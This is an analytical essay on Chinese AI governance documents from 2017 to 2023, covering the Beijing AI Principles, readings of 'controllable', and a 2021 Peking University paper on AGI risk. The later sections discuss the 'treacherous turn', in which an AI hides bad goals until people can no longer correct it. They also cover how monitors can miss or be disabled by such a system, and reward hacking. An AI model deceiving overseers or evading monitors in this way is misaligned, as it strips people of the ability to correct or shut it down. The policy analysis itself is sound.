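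The Asilomar text is also more precise about races. It calls for teams to cooperate so that they do not cut corners on safety standards, which explains why a race would be dangerous. A separate principle opposes an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories wanted investment in AI to come with funding for research on its beneficial use, but they gave no figure either.

Zeng almost certainly knew all this, because the Asilomar text is available in Chinese and he had started a project, Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, to collect such documents from around the world. Even if the Beijing drafters copied a line from a Western list to make their own look complete, as a sceptic could conclude, everyone else who wrote principles that spring could have copied it too, and most chose not to.

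On 22 May, three days before the Beijing release, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted what it called the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles and five recommendations to governments, and does not address AGI or superintelligence. Forty-two countries signed it, including the United States but not China, according to Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*. They agreed that AI systems should be "robust, safe and secure" throughout their lifecycle, which is close to the Beijing principle "Control Risks".

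The European Union's expert group came closer to the Beijing clause. It published the European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) for comment in December, received more than 500 comments, and presented the final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), on 8 April. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) summarised the guidelines the following week and listed "potential longer-term concerns" among them, with AGI that improves itself unsupervised as an example, although that wording may come from the December draft. The Europeans classed this as a concern, while the Chinese drafters also asked for research on it.

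Gal called the Beijing text's long-term outlook "unique among other global principles". That overstates the case if Asilomar counts, but she was discussing documents with government backing, and among those she has a point. The Asilomar signatories were individuals and could write whatever they believed. The OECD needed the consent of dozens of governments, and it left the subject out. So in the West, as in China, texts with more authority were less explicit about superintelligence. The Beijing principles fall somewhere in the middle on both authority and explicitness.

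### What foreign readers noticed

Three weeks before the release, The Christian Science Monitor's *In race to dominate AI, US researchers debate collaboration with China* reported the view that debate over AI ethics was "completely off limits" for scientists in China. The Shanghai debate and Zhao's essay had already contradicted that view. With the release, some of the country's leading universities had also endorsed a code of AI ethics and translated it.

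Yet the first English report, from Xinhua, left out the clause on superintelligence and did not mention AGI or the race. It covered human values, privacy, inclusiveness and jobs, and quoted Zeng on "our willingness to create a dialogue with the international society". Readers abroad who followed AI safety learned more. In June the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research on making AI safe, reported that the Beijing principles specifically mentioned control risks, AGI, superintelligence and AI races. Some people in the field were already looking for common ground with China on AGI. In January Brian Tse, who later founded Concordia AI, had proposed four ways to coordinate, including bridging ethical principles on "safe and reliable" AI, in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. On a forum page that linked to the Xinhua story, *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls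 for int’l cooperation*, a commenter warned people who had not clicked through that "Beijing" here meant a group of institutes and companies, mostly in the city, and not the national government. The warning was fair, and it also gave readers a reason to care less about the principles.

MIT Technology Review wrote about surveillance, under a headline about why Beijing suddenly cared about AI ethics. In the opening paragraphs, which the website EISMD reposted, the magazine noted that critics condemned China for using AI to monitor its citizens, yet the new code looked remarkably similar to Western ones. It thought readers might easily dismiss the talk of privacy as disingenuous, but saw a surprising willingness to discuss the subject. CMS's *Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a law firm's note of 5 June, repeated the headline and the point about surveillance but did not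 mention superintelligence.

Other readers did see the superintelligence clause. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported it about a week after the release, then remarked that China was "infamous" for monitoring its people. In October a German data-protection journal reprinted all fifteen principles in English.

TechNode gave the fullest assessment. It judged that the Beijing principles had more substance than the OECD's, partly because they acknowledged AGI and superintelligence. It also noted that many Chinese researchers knew the English-language statements on AI ethics, while few people abroad knew the Chinese ones. It then described what it called the dark side. Researchers with Chinese state funding had published a paper in 2018 on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity, and Alibaba had brought its smart-city system to Shanghai, with 1,100 biometric cameras, in the same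 month as the principles' release. TechNode thought the drafters were probably sincere, but found it "hard to take them seriously" given how China was using AI.

This is persuasive as a judgement on the principles as promises. If the clause on privacy did not restrain a member of the alliance in the month it endorsed the text, there is little reason to think the clause on superintelligence would restrain anyone later. But surveillance has no bearing on whether Zeng and his co-drafters were worried about superintelligence. A state can spy on its citizens and still employ scientists who fear losing control of a machine. A government that is unusually anxious about control might even listen to them more readily than others would. Many foreign readers in 2019 reasonably wanted to know what the principles implied for people under surveillance, and the last principle was irrelevant to that question.

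The press in Europe treated the European guidelines in much the same way. Legal Futures' *Ethical impacts from AI “unimaginable”, says EU think tank* opened with the tracking of individuals, secret scoring and autonomous weapons. Reporters in 2019 showed little interest in superintelligence wherever the document came from, so prejudice against China cannot be the whole reason they passed over the Beijing clause.

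The principles are still easy to miss. In July 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, published *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo collecting encouraging Chinese statements since 2017. The memo quotes Zeng at length but omits the principles he drafted. It was meant to collect statements by the Chinese government and by prominent individuals, and the principles came from a group of institutes.

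## "Safe and controllable" in official Chinese documents, 2017–2023

The Beijing AI Principles, which Zeng Yi and others drafted for an institute, were not binding on the government. But officials had been writing about the control of AI since July 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, called for its "safe, reliable, and controllable" development. Xi Jinping used nearly the same words in 2018, and committees, standards bodies and ministry think tanks repeated them for years. Whether the phrase concerns AI escaping human control depends largely on the meaning of *kekong* (可控), "controllable".

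### Who controls what

The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, combines *ke* ("can be") and *kong* ("control"). Like the English word, it doesn't specify who has control. Chinese officials may mean control by the state, by Chinese industry, or by the people who run the machine.

If the state is the controller, AI is controllable when the authorities can supervise the companies that make it, foresee its effects on jobs and public order, and stop uses they dislike. A chatbot that never criticised the party would count as controllable in this sense even if its makers did not understand how it worked.

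When "controllable" means controllable by Chinese industry, the danger is dependence on foreign suppliers. The full term is *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), "self-reliant and controllable". DigiChina, a project that translates Chinese technology policy, usually writes "independent" or "indigenous" for *zizhu*. According to an editor's note in a 2025 discussion among specialists in DigiChina's *Forum*, the clear meaning is independence from "problematic foreign dependencies or interference". A Chinese-made chip is controllable in this sense whatever program runs on it, but an American chip is not, because Washington can cut off the supply.

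If the controller is a human operator, or humanity in general, an AI system is controllable as long as people can correct it or switch it off. *Kekong* ("controllable") is the opposite of loss of control only in this sense.

The meaning of "controllable" matters for policy as well as for translation. A government might call for controllable AI because it fears dependence on American chips, which is a reason to build its own AI quickly, or because it fears losing control of AI, which is a reason to go slowly.

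### The plan of 2017

The State Council completed its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the text available in English on 1 August. The plan outranks anything a single ministry issues, and the State Council sent it to every province and ministry with orders to carry it out. But it is a programme for officials and does not itself impose duties or penalties on companies.

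Most of the plan concerns growth. Its goal was for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. The call for control ends a paragraph on the uncertainties of AI, which the drafters thought might change employment, upset law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. The State Council therefore called on officials to take precautions and "ensure the safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控发展).

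The three adjectives describe the *development* of AI. A government can steer an industry's development without being able to control every machine the industry makes, so the grammar suggests that "controllable" means controllable by the state.

The shorter form *anquan kekong* (安全可控), "secure and controllable", appears twice more. In one place the drafters wanted China to lead in theory, take the "commanding heights" of technology and keep applications secure and controllable. The other is in a section on supervision, which begins with AI's effects on national security and state secrets. Officials are to keep the development of AI within a secure and controllable range, watching its effect on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. This passage is probably the best evidence of what the State Council feared in 2017, because it was an obvious place to mention long-term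 dangers and the drafters mentioned only the effect on social ethics.

The plan's demand for control could easily have been more drastic, given its ambitions for the technology. The plan calls on scientists to develop hybrid systems of people and machines whose learning and thinking approach or exceed human intelligence. A box of research topics includes mathematical models of "general artificial intelligence" (通用人工智能). The plan does not connect either aim with its demand for control.

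One possible exception is a passage on global governance that calls for China to help study "robot alienation" (机器人异化) as a problem all countries share. In Marxist writing, which Chinese officials study, alienation means that something people have made comes to dominate them as an alien power. Applied to robots, that comes close to loss of control. But the term can also mean that machines estrange people from one another, which was one of Zhao Tingyang's worries, and the passage does not define it.

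The expression *zizhu kekong* does not appear in the plan. The plan does show concern about self-reliance, since it says China is well behind in high-end chips and calls for a Chinese self-driving platform, but it does not use "controllable" to express that concern.

### Xi's sentence of October 2018

On 31 October 2018 the Politburo held its study session on AI, where Gao Wen lectured and Xi then spoke. A speech to the Politburo carries more political weight than any ministry's regulation, though it does not legally bind companies. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of the official report, published five days later, cites the scholar Yiyi Lu's view that such sessions teach the leaders, send signals to lower officials and help the leadership reach a consensus. DigiChina also noted that official media had given far less detail in English than in Chinese.

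Xi said that officials must study and guard against the potential risks of AI's development, protect the people's interests and national security, and 确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控. DigiChina translated the last part as "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable". The word "development" has gone from the end of the phrase, so the adjectives now describe AI itself. A translator who wanted to remove the ambiguity could write any of these:

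- "ensure that AI is secure, reliable and under the authorities' supervision" (control by the state);
- "ensure that our AI is secure, reliable and independent of foreign suppliers" (*zizhu kekong*);
- "ensure that AI systems are safe, reliable and under human control" (control over the machine).

The rest of the speech is evidence against reading "controllable" as independence from suppliers. Xi had already demanded that independence in a passage on research, where he wanted the core technologies of AI "firmly grasped in our own hands". He had little reason to repeat the demand, in vaguer words, in a passage about risk. He also left out *zizhu* ("independent"). When he addressed the Politburo on AI again, in April 2025, he used the two expressions separately. In the Chinese report of that session, *zizhu kekong* ("independent and controllable") describes the basic hardware and software of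 AI. As contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* pointed out, he also repeated the 2018 wording, "safe, reliable and controllable", for AI itself.

Officials who deal with cybersecurity often have suppliers in mind even when they write *anquan kekong* without *zizhu*. A collection of Xi's remarks on internet policy, which Sichuan University compiled in 2019, includes an instruction to give equal weight to "secure and controllable" and "open innovation". The two need balancing only if security limits openness in some way, most obviously by restricting foreign technology.

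There is more support for reading "controllable" as control by the state. The sentence itself mentions national security. Just before it, Xi had asked for more AI in public security, in government decision-making and in "social governance", a party term that includes keeping public order. A leader who wants AI in those places will want the authorities to keep firm control of it. The next sentence calls for research on legal, ethical and social issues and for new laws, which are also instruments of the state.

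The word "reliable" is the best evidence that "controllable" meant control over the machine. A government can supervise an industry whose products are unreliable, but reliability is a property of the product, and it would be odd to put the word between "safe" and "controllable" if those two had nothing to do with how AI systems behave. Xi also mentioned "autonomous operation" as one of the new features of AI, but he did so among the reasons for developing AI faster, and he said nothing about machines that resist their operators or become more intelligent than people. Gao Wen may have raised such things in his lecture, but the official report says only that he explained the issue and gave his opinions and suggestions.

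Sheehan concludes that when senior leaders used this phrase, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI rather than the technical safety of the systems. This seems mostly right for the 2018 speech, but it is too strong if it means the message excluded technical safety, because some of the officials and engineers who had to act on Xi's sentence took it to include that. Standards experts and a state think tank later quoted the sentence at the start of white papers about software that fails, leaks data or makes decisions that cannot be explained. The wording was broad enough to cover the work of each group, as is normal for an instruction from the top of the party.

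Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature that autumn shows how easily an English reader could read too much into such language. Tan told the lawmakers that AI might bring "loss of control over security", the first in a series of parallel phrases that went on to list the loss of legal precision, moral standards, ethical order and privacy. On its own the phrase sounds like a warning about runaway machines, but he did not explain what losing control would involve. He also described, without endorsing its view, a "devil camp" that considered AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons and a possible cause of a third world war. He said general AI was still at its starting stage, with a long way to go.

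### Two texts from the science ministry's committee

In February 2019 the office in charge of the 2017 plan set up an expert committee on AI governance under the science ministry. The committee issued its eight Governance Principles on 17 June, about three weeks after the Beijing AI Principles. The Governance Principles are soft law, with no penalty for violating them.

The preamble repeats Xi's three adjectives (确保人工智能安全可靠可控). In the fifth principle, titled *anquan kekong*, the committee was clearer than Xi about what it wanted to control. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) reads "AI systems should continuously improve transparency, explainability, reliability, and controllability". Controllability here is a quality of the system that engineers can improve.

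The committee used another word, *guankong* (管控), for control by the authorities, in the sense of administration. The same principle calls for the ability to assess AI's safety and to exercise *guankong*. In Chinese, this phrase is identical to one of the State Council's goals for 2025. DigiChina's translators wrote "control capabilities" in 2017 and "management capabilities" in 2019, so a reader of the English would not notice that the committee had copied the phrase.

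Translations of the main phrase vary even more. DigiChina translated it as "safe, reliable, and controllable" in 2017, "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018 and "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2019, although the Chinese adjectives were the same each time. On its own website, the Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019), chose "safety, reliability and controllability". All of these are defensible, since *anquan* can mean either safety or security. But an American who read only the 2018 version would have thought of hackers and spies, whereas the Institute's version alone might have suggested AI safety.

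The fifth principle also covers robustness and resistance to interference, which are as relevant to a face-recognition camera as to a superintelligence. The committee looked further ahead in its eighth principle, on "agile governance", which called for continuous research on the potential risks of "more advanced" AI in future (更高级人工智能), so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. DigiChina translates 人类 ("humanity") as "society", which makes the aim sound more domestic than it was. The ministry's committee had more authority than the Beijing drafters, but its wording was vaguer than their equivalent clause, which had named AGI and superintelligence.

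The committee's second text, the Ethical Norms, came out on 25 September 2021. It is longer, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones, and it applies to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI. The fourth basic requirement, on controllability and trustworthiness, ends with 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, translated as "Ensure that AI is always under human control" in an English version, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Specialist Committee, 2021).

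The wording in the Norms differs from "controllable" in two ways. First, it names a controller, which none of the earlier phrases did, and that controller is humanity rather than the state or Chinese industry. Second, it requires people to always be in control, not just able to take control. Nobody is controlling a car while its driver is asleep, but the car is still controllable because the driver could wake up and take the wheel.

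The sentence before it requires that people be able to accept or refuse a service that AI provides, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or terminate an AI system's operation at any time. The right to shut a system down goes further than anything in the Beijing AI Principles, and is the one people would most need if a system began to act against them.

A right to terminate an AI system does not guarantee the ability to do so. The committee did not say how developers should ensure that a system can be stopped, who should test it, or what to do if a system copies itself elsewhere or persuades its operators to leave it running. It also gave the right to "humans" in general. A person using a video app can close the app but can't turn off the company's recommendation system, and the Norms do not specify whether the company must do so on request. The Norms include no penalties or means of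 enforcement.

It is also unclear whether the committee was thinking of AGI. According to its introduction, the drafters had considered public concerns about privacy, bias, discrimination and fairness. The rights to refuse or withdraw from a service look like consumer protection, and "human control" could be the general principle behind them, that people should make their own decisions rather than leave them to an algorithm. The sixth basic requirement is not to underestimate or exaggerate ethical risks, which could have been a warning to either side of the argument over strong AI.

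In *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, Shen wrote in the South China Morning Post that the Norms fitted Beijing's campaign to rein in its technology giants, which was the natural story that autumn. But Shen also quoted Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, who thought the state was considering AI's long-term effects very seriously, "from social alienation to existential risks". She called the approach heavy-handed and the thinking "remarkably forward-looking". At least one Western specialist had therefore connected a Chinese government text with existential risk in an English-language newspaper more than a year before ChatGPT.

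Sheehan treats the line about human control as an exception to his view of the leaders' phrase. He calls it the first hint that worries about the most advanced AI were entering policy discussion, though he adds that soft law from a single ministry did not necessarily reflect the party leadership's views. The wording supports him, because a system beyond human control would plainly break the rule, even if the drafters had only shopping apps in mind. No earlier text from the State Council, Xi or the committee set a rule that such a system would plainly break. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the demand for human control in October 2023, which gave it the leadership's approval.

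### What the engineers wrote

The hints began well before 2021 if one counts the ministries' think tanks. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry, put its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* online on 24 January 2018, nine months before Xi's speech. More than 30 companies and research bodies had worked on it. Such white papers describe a field and recommend standards for it, but have no legal force.

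DigiChina published Jeffrey Ding's translation of excerpts, *Translation* (2018), in June. In the section on safety, the drafters wrote that once started, an AI system makes decisions without further instructions from a controller. Those decisions "may have unforeseen consequences for humanity", and the designers may not be able to predict them.

They then compared AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear programme needs large and expensive facilities, which a government can find and guard. They argued that anyone with the right skills can make an AI product anywhere with a computer and an internet connection, and that nobody can reliably track the program or how far it has spread. Since traditional controls do not work, they suggested that regulators build control into the system's goals. How an AI system pursues its goals depends on its initial settings, so its designers should make those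 goals consistent with the interests and morals of most people. The system should then make relatively safe decisions even in circumstances its designers did not foresee.

Researchers now call this the alignment problem, and the white paper describes it quite well for a document about technical standards. Its solution is much weaker, because the drafters assumed that designers can choose a system's goals through its initial settings, but a system that learns from data may pick up goals that nobody chose. The nuclear comparison now only partly holds. The most capable models now need enormous data centres, which are about as hard to hide as a nuclear plant, although a finished model can still spread as easily as the drafters feared.

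Elsewhere the white paper proposes that the authorities regulate and assess AI systems that directly affect human life and safety and "may constitute threats to humans". That wording is broad enough to cover a badly designed self-driving car, so it is weak evidence of concern about extinction, although it can read that way out of context. The section on safety is better evidence of worry about control, because it explains how the danger would arise. The white paper does not favor leaving all control to the state either, and warns that government departments might misuse the personal data that AI lets them collect.

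The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), another state think tank, used "controllable" very differently. Its white paper on AI security, excerpted at length in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), begins with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and the Asilomar principles, so the drafters knew the Western literature on dangerous AI. But the risks they listed range from network vulnerabilities and biased data to unemployment and threats to the political system. They also recommended using AI to censor content and monitor public opinion, as contributions to *anquan*.

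The white paper recommends "secure and controllable development" of sensors, chips and basic algorithms to solve the "stranglehold" problem, a common Chinese expression for foreign control over parts that China cannot make. Here "controllable" has the meaning it has in *zizhu kekong*, even though *zizhu* is missing. A few paragraphs later, the white paper recommends making AI more consistent with human values, avoiding an AI arms race between countries, and pursuing international research that would help move AI from specialised towards general intelligence. It evidently treats all these goals as compatible.

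TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, followed with a white paper in October 2019. According to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards, 29 companies and institutions compiled it, including Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and IBM's Chinese subsidiary. An English translation was ready by May 2020.

The passage on "emergence" (涌现性) and "autonomy" in TC260's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) has since attracted the most attention. In English translation, it is milder than its reputation as an early official warning about AI that improves itself. It describes emergence as complex behaviour that arises from simple rules, so that no single step of the program accounts for the result. Autonomy, in "today's weak AI", mainly means that intelligent behaviour organises itself, in that deep-learning algorithms can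 "learn and evolve" from huge amounts of unlabelled data without a programmer's intervention.

The drafters mentioned both properties to explain why neural networks are black boxes, that is, why nobody can see how they reach their decisions. An algorithm that evolves as it trains on more data is different from the AI system Huang Tiejun imagined in 2015, which would redesign itself to become more intelligent. The drafters also limited their point to weak AI. Reading the passage as a warning about an intelligence explosion therefore goes too far. The passage does describe a real obstacle to control, much the same one that Zhang Bo complained of at Wuzhen.

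The rest of the white paper confirms this. Its preface quotes Xi's 2018 sentence, and the paper then discusses attacks on AI systems. A few changes to a stop sign can make a car's software classify it as a speed limit sign. An attacker can corrupt a model's training data, or copy a model by sending it many queries. The face-recognition company SenseNets had exposed the data of more than 2.5 million people by leaving a database without a password. The translator considered "security" the better word for *anquan* in most of the text, which seems right.

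TC260's recommendations go a little further. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper, Section 5* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy, proposes setting up an early-warning system for "highly dangerous" AI risks as soon as possible. Experts would draw up a catalogue of technologies, products and applications that could cause serious harm, and write plans and management standards for them. The paper does not specify what the catalogue would contain. The same list of recommendations proposes rules for the AI supply chain, including requirements for what telecoms, energy, transport and finance companies may buy. The paper thus treats both dangerous AI and untrustworthy suppliers as matters of *anquan*.

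By July 2021 CAICT had become more cautious. That month it published the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) with a research institute of the online retailer JD. The preface also starts from Xi's sentence, and the paper treats AI's stability, explainability and fairness as the core issues. According to the summary that comes with the English translation, it also recommends a cautious approach to AGI research, whereas the think tank's earlier white paper had encouraged the move towards general intelligence. The recommendation came two months before the Ethical Norms. It was not binding, and CAICT placed it beside more ordinary proposals such as insurance policies for AI.

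TC260 returned to the subject after ChatGPT's release, when it wrote safety requirements for companies that offer generative AI. Companies must test their models' output for bias, privacy violations and political content. An early draft, probably the one TC260 circulated for comment in October 2023, also mentioned "long-term risks", including AI that deceives people or helps produce biological weapons.

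The committee had already touched on deception in its 2019 white paper, in a survey of other countries' ethical principles. The survey included a British parliamentary committee's view that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The later draft, which also set tests for Chinese companies' products, treated deception as a risk those companies should bear in mind. It also mentioned biological weapons, so the drafters were clearly considering harm on a catastrophic scale.

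TC260 then began to turn its requirements, a technical document, into a national standard, which has more authority. The first draft of that standard no longer mentioned long-term risks. The drafters may have thought that a standard should contain only things a company can test, and in 2023 hardly anyone knew how to test a model for deception. Someone higher up may also not have shared the concern. TC260 took up these risks again in the frameworks it published from 2024 onwards.

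## Two Chinese studies of 2021: a paper on AGI risk and a survey

On 1 June 2021, about a month before CAICT advised caution in AGI research, seven computer scientists at Peking University published a paper on the risks of AGI. They wrote that if AI undergoes an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which it keeps improving itself, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". That same month Zeng Yi, who had led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, surveyed about a thousand people in China on whether strong AI threatens humanity's existence. Most thought it does, but most also thought that people should develop it.

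### Who wrote the paper, and who paid for it

*Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a seven-page paper in a Chinese Academy of Engineering journal, describes where the danger comes from, how to assess it and what to do about it. Liu Yuqing is the first author, and the last two are Huang Tiejun, who had written about a "super brain" in 2015, and Gao Wen. Senior scientists are often listed last, so the younger authors may have done most of the writing. But the paper draws heavily on Huang's ideas, including the idea that AGI might run on a "neurocomputer" modelled on the brain.

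Gao's involvement is the main reason to treat the paper as more than an academic exercise. He lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, and it held no further study session on the subject until 2025, as the newsletter ChinaTalk pointed out. DigiChina lists him as a member of the committee that advises on carrying out the 2017 AI plan. *Notice of the Office of the Ministry of Education Regarding the Establishment*, a ministry document in CSET's translation, lists him as deputy chief of an AI advisory group at the ministry and a former deputy director of the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds basic research.

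So the man China's leaders had chosen to explain AI to them put his name to a warning of catastrophe. Nobody outside the room knows whether he gave them the same warning when he lectured them, two and a half years before the paper came out. He could sound quite different in public. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research*, published in July 2022, quotes him as saying that Chinese AI will reach the world's leading level by 2030.

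A consulting project of the Chinese Academy of Engineering funded the paper. The project's title translates roughly as "Research on a Development Strategy for the Security and Self-Reliant Controllability of New Generation AI", and includes *zizhu kekong*, the phrase for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. The journal printed the same title above the paper as the heading of a special topic, so an official who saw only that heading would have expected something about chips.

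The paper itself has little about self-reliance. Liu and colleagues warned that malicious third-party components could bring a system down, and they wanted China to train more local talent. But their example of useful standardisation is CUDA, the software of the American chipmaker Nvidia, which a self-reliant industry would have to replace. The title shows that the funders put AGI risk on the same list as dependence on foreign technology, under the single word *anquan*. That grouping evidently did not stop Liu and colleagues from writing about superintelligence.

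### Three sources of danger

Liu and colleagues had a more demanding idea of AGI than most researchers do. They expected it to handle many kinds of intelligent behaviour, but also to be conscious and to have values, perhaps even instincts, so that it might become a "machine with a soul". They acknowledged that Chinese scientists disagreed about whether to build such a machine, citing Zhang Bo's view that true AI was still very far off, Zhou Zhihua's advice against active research on strong AI, and Huang's reply to Zhou that nobody can halt the evolution of intelligence. They did not take sides, but concluded that the research brings both risks and opportunities, and that the people doing it need safeguards and codes of conduct.

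They traced the danger to models that nobody can interpret, to unreliable algorithms and hardware, and to consciousness that nobody can control.

The paper's example of an uninterpretable model is a medical system running on a neurocomputer. Doctors can count how often its diagnoses are right, but they can't completely trust any particular diagnosis without knowing what the system took into account. The problem is worse for AGI, because if people can't see how a system works, they can't confirm that it is still pursuing the goal they gave it.

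The paper's examples of unreliability come from ordinary engineering. A European rocket failed because a number was too large for its hardware to store. A wrong assumption in a financial system led to a flash crash on Wall Street, which the paper said cost more than a trillion dollars. The paper predicted that AGI would have bugs too, and that hackers would attack it once people used it widely.

The paper then turns to a different kind of danger, uncontrollable consciousness. In this scenario, people design the first version of a self-improving system and can control it well. The system then works out its own rules of evolution, possibly much more efficiently than people could. Each improvement speeds up the next, until the system understands far more than its makers.

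None of these steps requires the machine to feel anything, but Liu and colleagues put consciousness in the heading and described it as the thing that escapes control, much as some speakers in the Shanghai debate had done.

The essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* compares the three sources with an older Western division of AI safety into assurance (being able to check a system), robustness and specification (giving it the right goal). Assurance and robustness match quite well, but specification matches uncontrollable consciousness less neatly, since a program can have the wrong goal from the start without being conscious or improving itself.

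### Capability, motivation and behaviour

Liu and colleagues assessed capability using an image by the roboticist Hans Moravec, taken from *Life 3.0* (2017) by the physicist Max Tegmark. Human abilities form a landscape in which higher ground represents tasks that are harder for computers. The sea covers what computers can already do, and it keeps rising. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design, because machines then take over the research from people.

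On motivation, Liu and colleagues saw no need to worry about an AI that is weak and under control. They wrote that once an AI is conscious and surpasses people in everything, it becomes hard to tell whether it will keep obeying. They called this the "treacherous turn", a term from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but left out the deception it involves. In Bostrom's account, an AI with bad goals may behave well *because* it is weak. It works out that people would correct it or switch it off if it showed its goals, so it waits until they no longer can. A weak AI's obedience is therefore much less reassuring than Liu and colleagues thought.

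The 2021 paper on AGI risk compares people and AGI to a principal and an agent, such as an owner and a hired manager whose interests may differ from the owner's. An AGI can adapt its strategy to what it knows, so good behaviour in early tests doesn't show that it will behave well later. The paper concludes that "behaviorist methods may fail". That would be a problem for any regulator that relies on testing, as TC260 did two years later when it told companies to test their models' output.

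In the abstract, Liu and colleagues promise a "risk assessment system", but they give no scale or procedure, and their only threshold is the point at which AI can design AI. A developer who followed their scheme would know what to ask about an AI system and that testing might not give the answer.

### The proposed defences

As defences at the research stage, Liu and colleagues wanted better mathematical theories of why deep learning works, and models of AGI based on the structure of the brain. Their most concrete proposal divides an AGI into two networks, with a values network guiding an action network. Because the values network is too complex for engineers to constrain directly, they add explicit rules to the action network to block individual wrong actions. A separate monitor interrupts the system if its behaviour over a period departs from acceptable values.

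The newsletter essay likens ideas of this kind to what Western researchers now call AI control, which means finding ways to safely use a system people don't trust. The idea is sensible, but the paper's own warning about behaviour applies to it. A monitor that looks for bad behaviour won't find any in a system that is waiting for a chance to misbehave. It could still catch the system when the bad behaviour starts, provided the system hasn't already learned to disable the monitor.

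The paper also proposed standards for model design, training methods, datasets and security guarantees. The main reasons it gave for standardising design and training were that models would be easier to move between machines and would run faster. Although the paper listed these two standards among its defences against AGI risk, they would probably help someone build AGI sooner.

Other defences belong to the stage when people use AGI. They include detecting deepfakes, guarding against design errors in cars and aircraft, and choosing a system's motives in advance. For this last task Liu and colleagues listed four methods, all from *Superintelligence*:

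- Direct specification, in which programmers write down rules or a goal. Asimov's rule against harming humans leaves open what counts as "harm" and who counts as "human". A machine with the goal of making people smile might stimulate their facial muscles.
- Domesticity, in which programmers give the system such modest ambitions that it limits its own activity.
- Augmentation, in which they start with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent. Its motives may not survive the change.
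- Indirect normativity, in which they give the AI a process for working out which standards to follow.

The paper summarizes Bostrom fairly and openly acknowledges the weaknesses, but it never states a preferred method. Filing the subject under the use of AGI is also odd, because by the time people are using a superintelligence it is too late to choose its motives.

Liu and colleagues also suggested loading human values into the machine, and this proposal draws the strongest criticism. The newsletter essay describes the paper as "rather meandering" and perhaps conceptually confused. Liu and colleagues called evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep the ones that score well, a feasible route to human values. They then turned to reinforcement learning without explaining where the feedback would come from. In the next paragraph they concluded that reproducing the way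 humans acquired values would be extremely difficult, and possible only by simulating a whole brain.

The essay gives two other examples. The paper recommended meta-learning, or learning how to learn, partly because it would make models easier to interpret. The critic allows that one learning mechanism might be easier to understand than dozens of specialised ones, but adds that it might also be more abstract and therefore harder. The paper also uses "consciousness" in two senses: in one passage it is something like the human ability to learn efficiently, which researchers should develop, and elsewhere it is the quality that lets a machine escape control.

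These objections seem right about the engineering, since nobody could build a safe AGI from this paper. They matter less if the paper is read as evidence of what senior Chinese scientists thought. Despite its confusions, it shows that senior Chinese scientists had encountered the main arguments about losing control of superintelligence and thought them worth repeating under their own names.

Liu and colleagues drew heavily but unevenly on Western work. Bostrom's book supplied most of the argument about motives, and Tegmark supplied the landscape. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, gets a single sentence, as an example of OpenAI analysing possible dangers, although three of its six authors worked at Google and only one at OpenAI. "Concrete Problems" describes practical problems such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without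 doing what its designers wanted. Liu and colleagues could have used that example, since reward hacking happens in ordinary machine learning and requires neither consciousness nor superintelligence.

### The "default result"

The sentence about catastrophe is in the conclusion, and it makes a stronger claim than the pages before it. In a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom had argued that it plausibly was. Liu and colleagues wrote "inevitably" but gave no new argument for the stronger claim.

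However, "inevitably" should be read together with "default", which means what happens if nobody acts to prevent it. The paper goes on to call for countermeasures. The sentence also applies only if there is an intelligence explosion, and the paper gives no date or probability for one. Rather than predicting the end of the world, the paper warns that an intelligence explosion would be a disaster if nobody had prepared for it.

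They wanted humanity to design a "controlled intelligence explosion", with the right foundations in place at the start, and didn't recommend preventing one. But they had just written that AGI should serve people passively and should not learn on its own initiative. It is hard to see how such a machine could take part in even a controlled intelligence explosion, or why anyone would want to teach it to learn how to learn.

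Liu and colleagues admitted in the introduction that China lagged behind the international frontier in AGI safety research, and that its academics and companies paid more attention to developing AI. This would have interested Kelley and other sceptics, because it is evidence that concern about AGI was uncommon in China in 2021, even though the paper itself is the best Chinese evidence of such concern.

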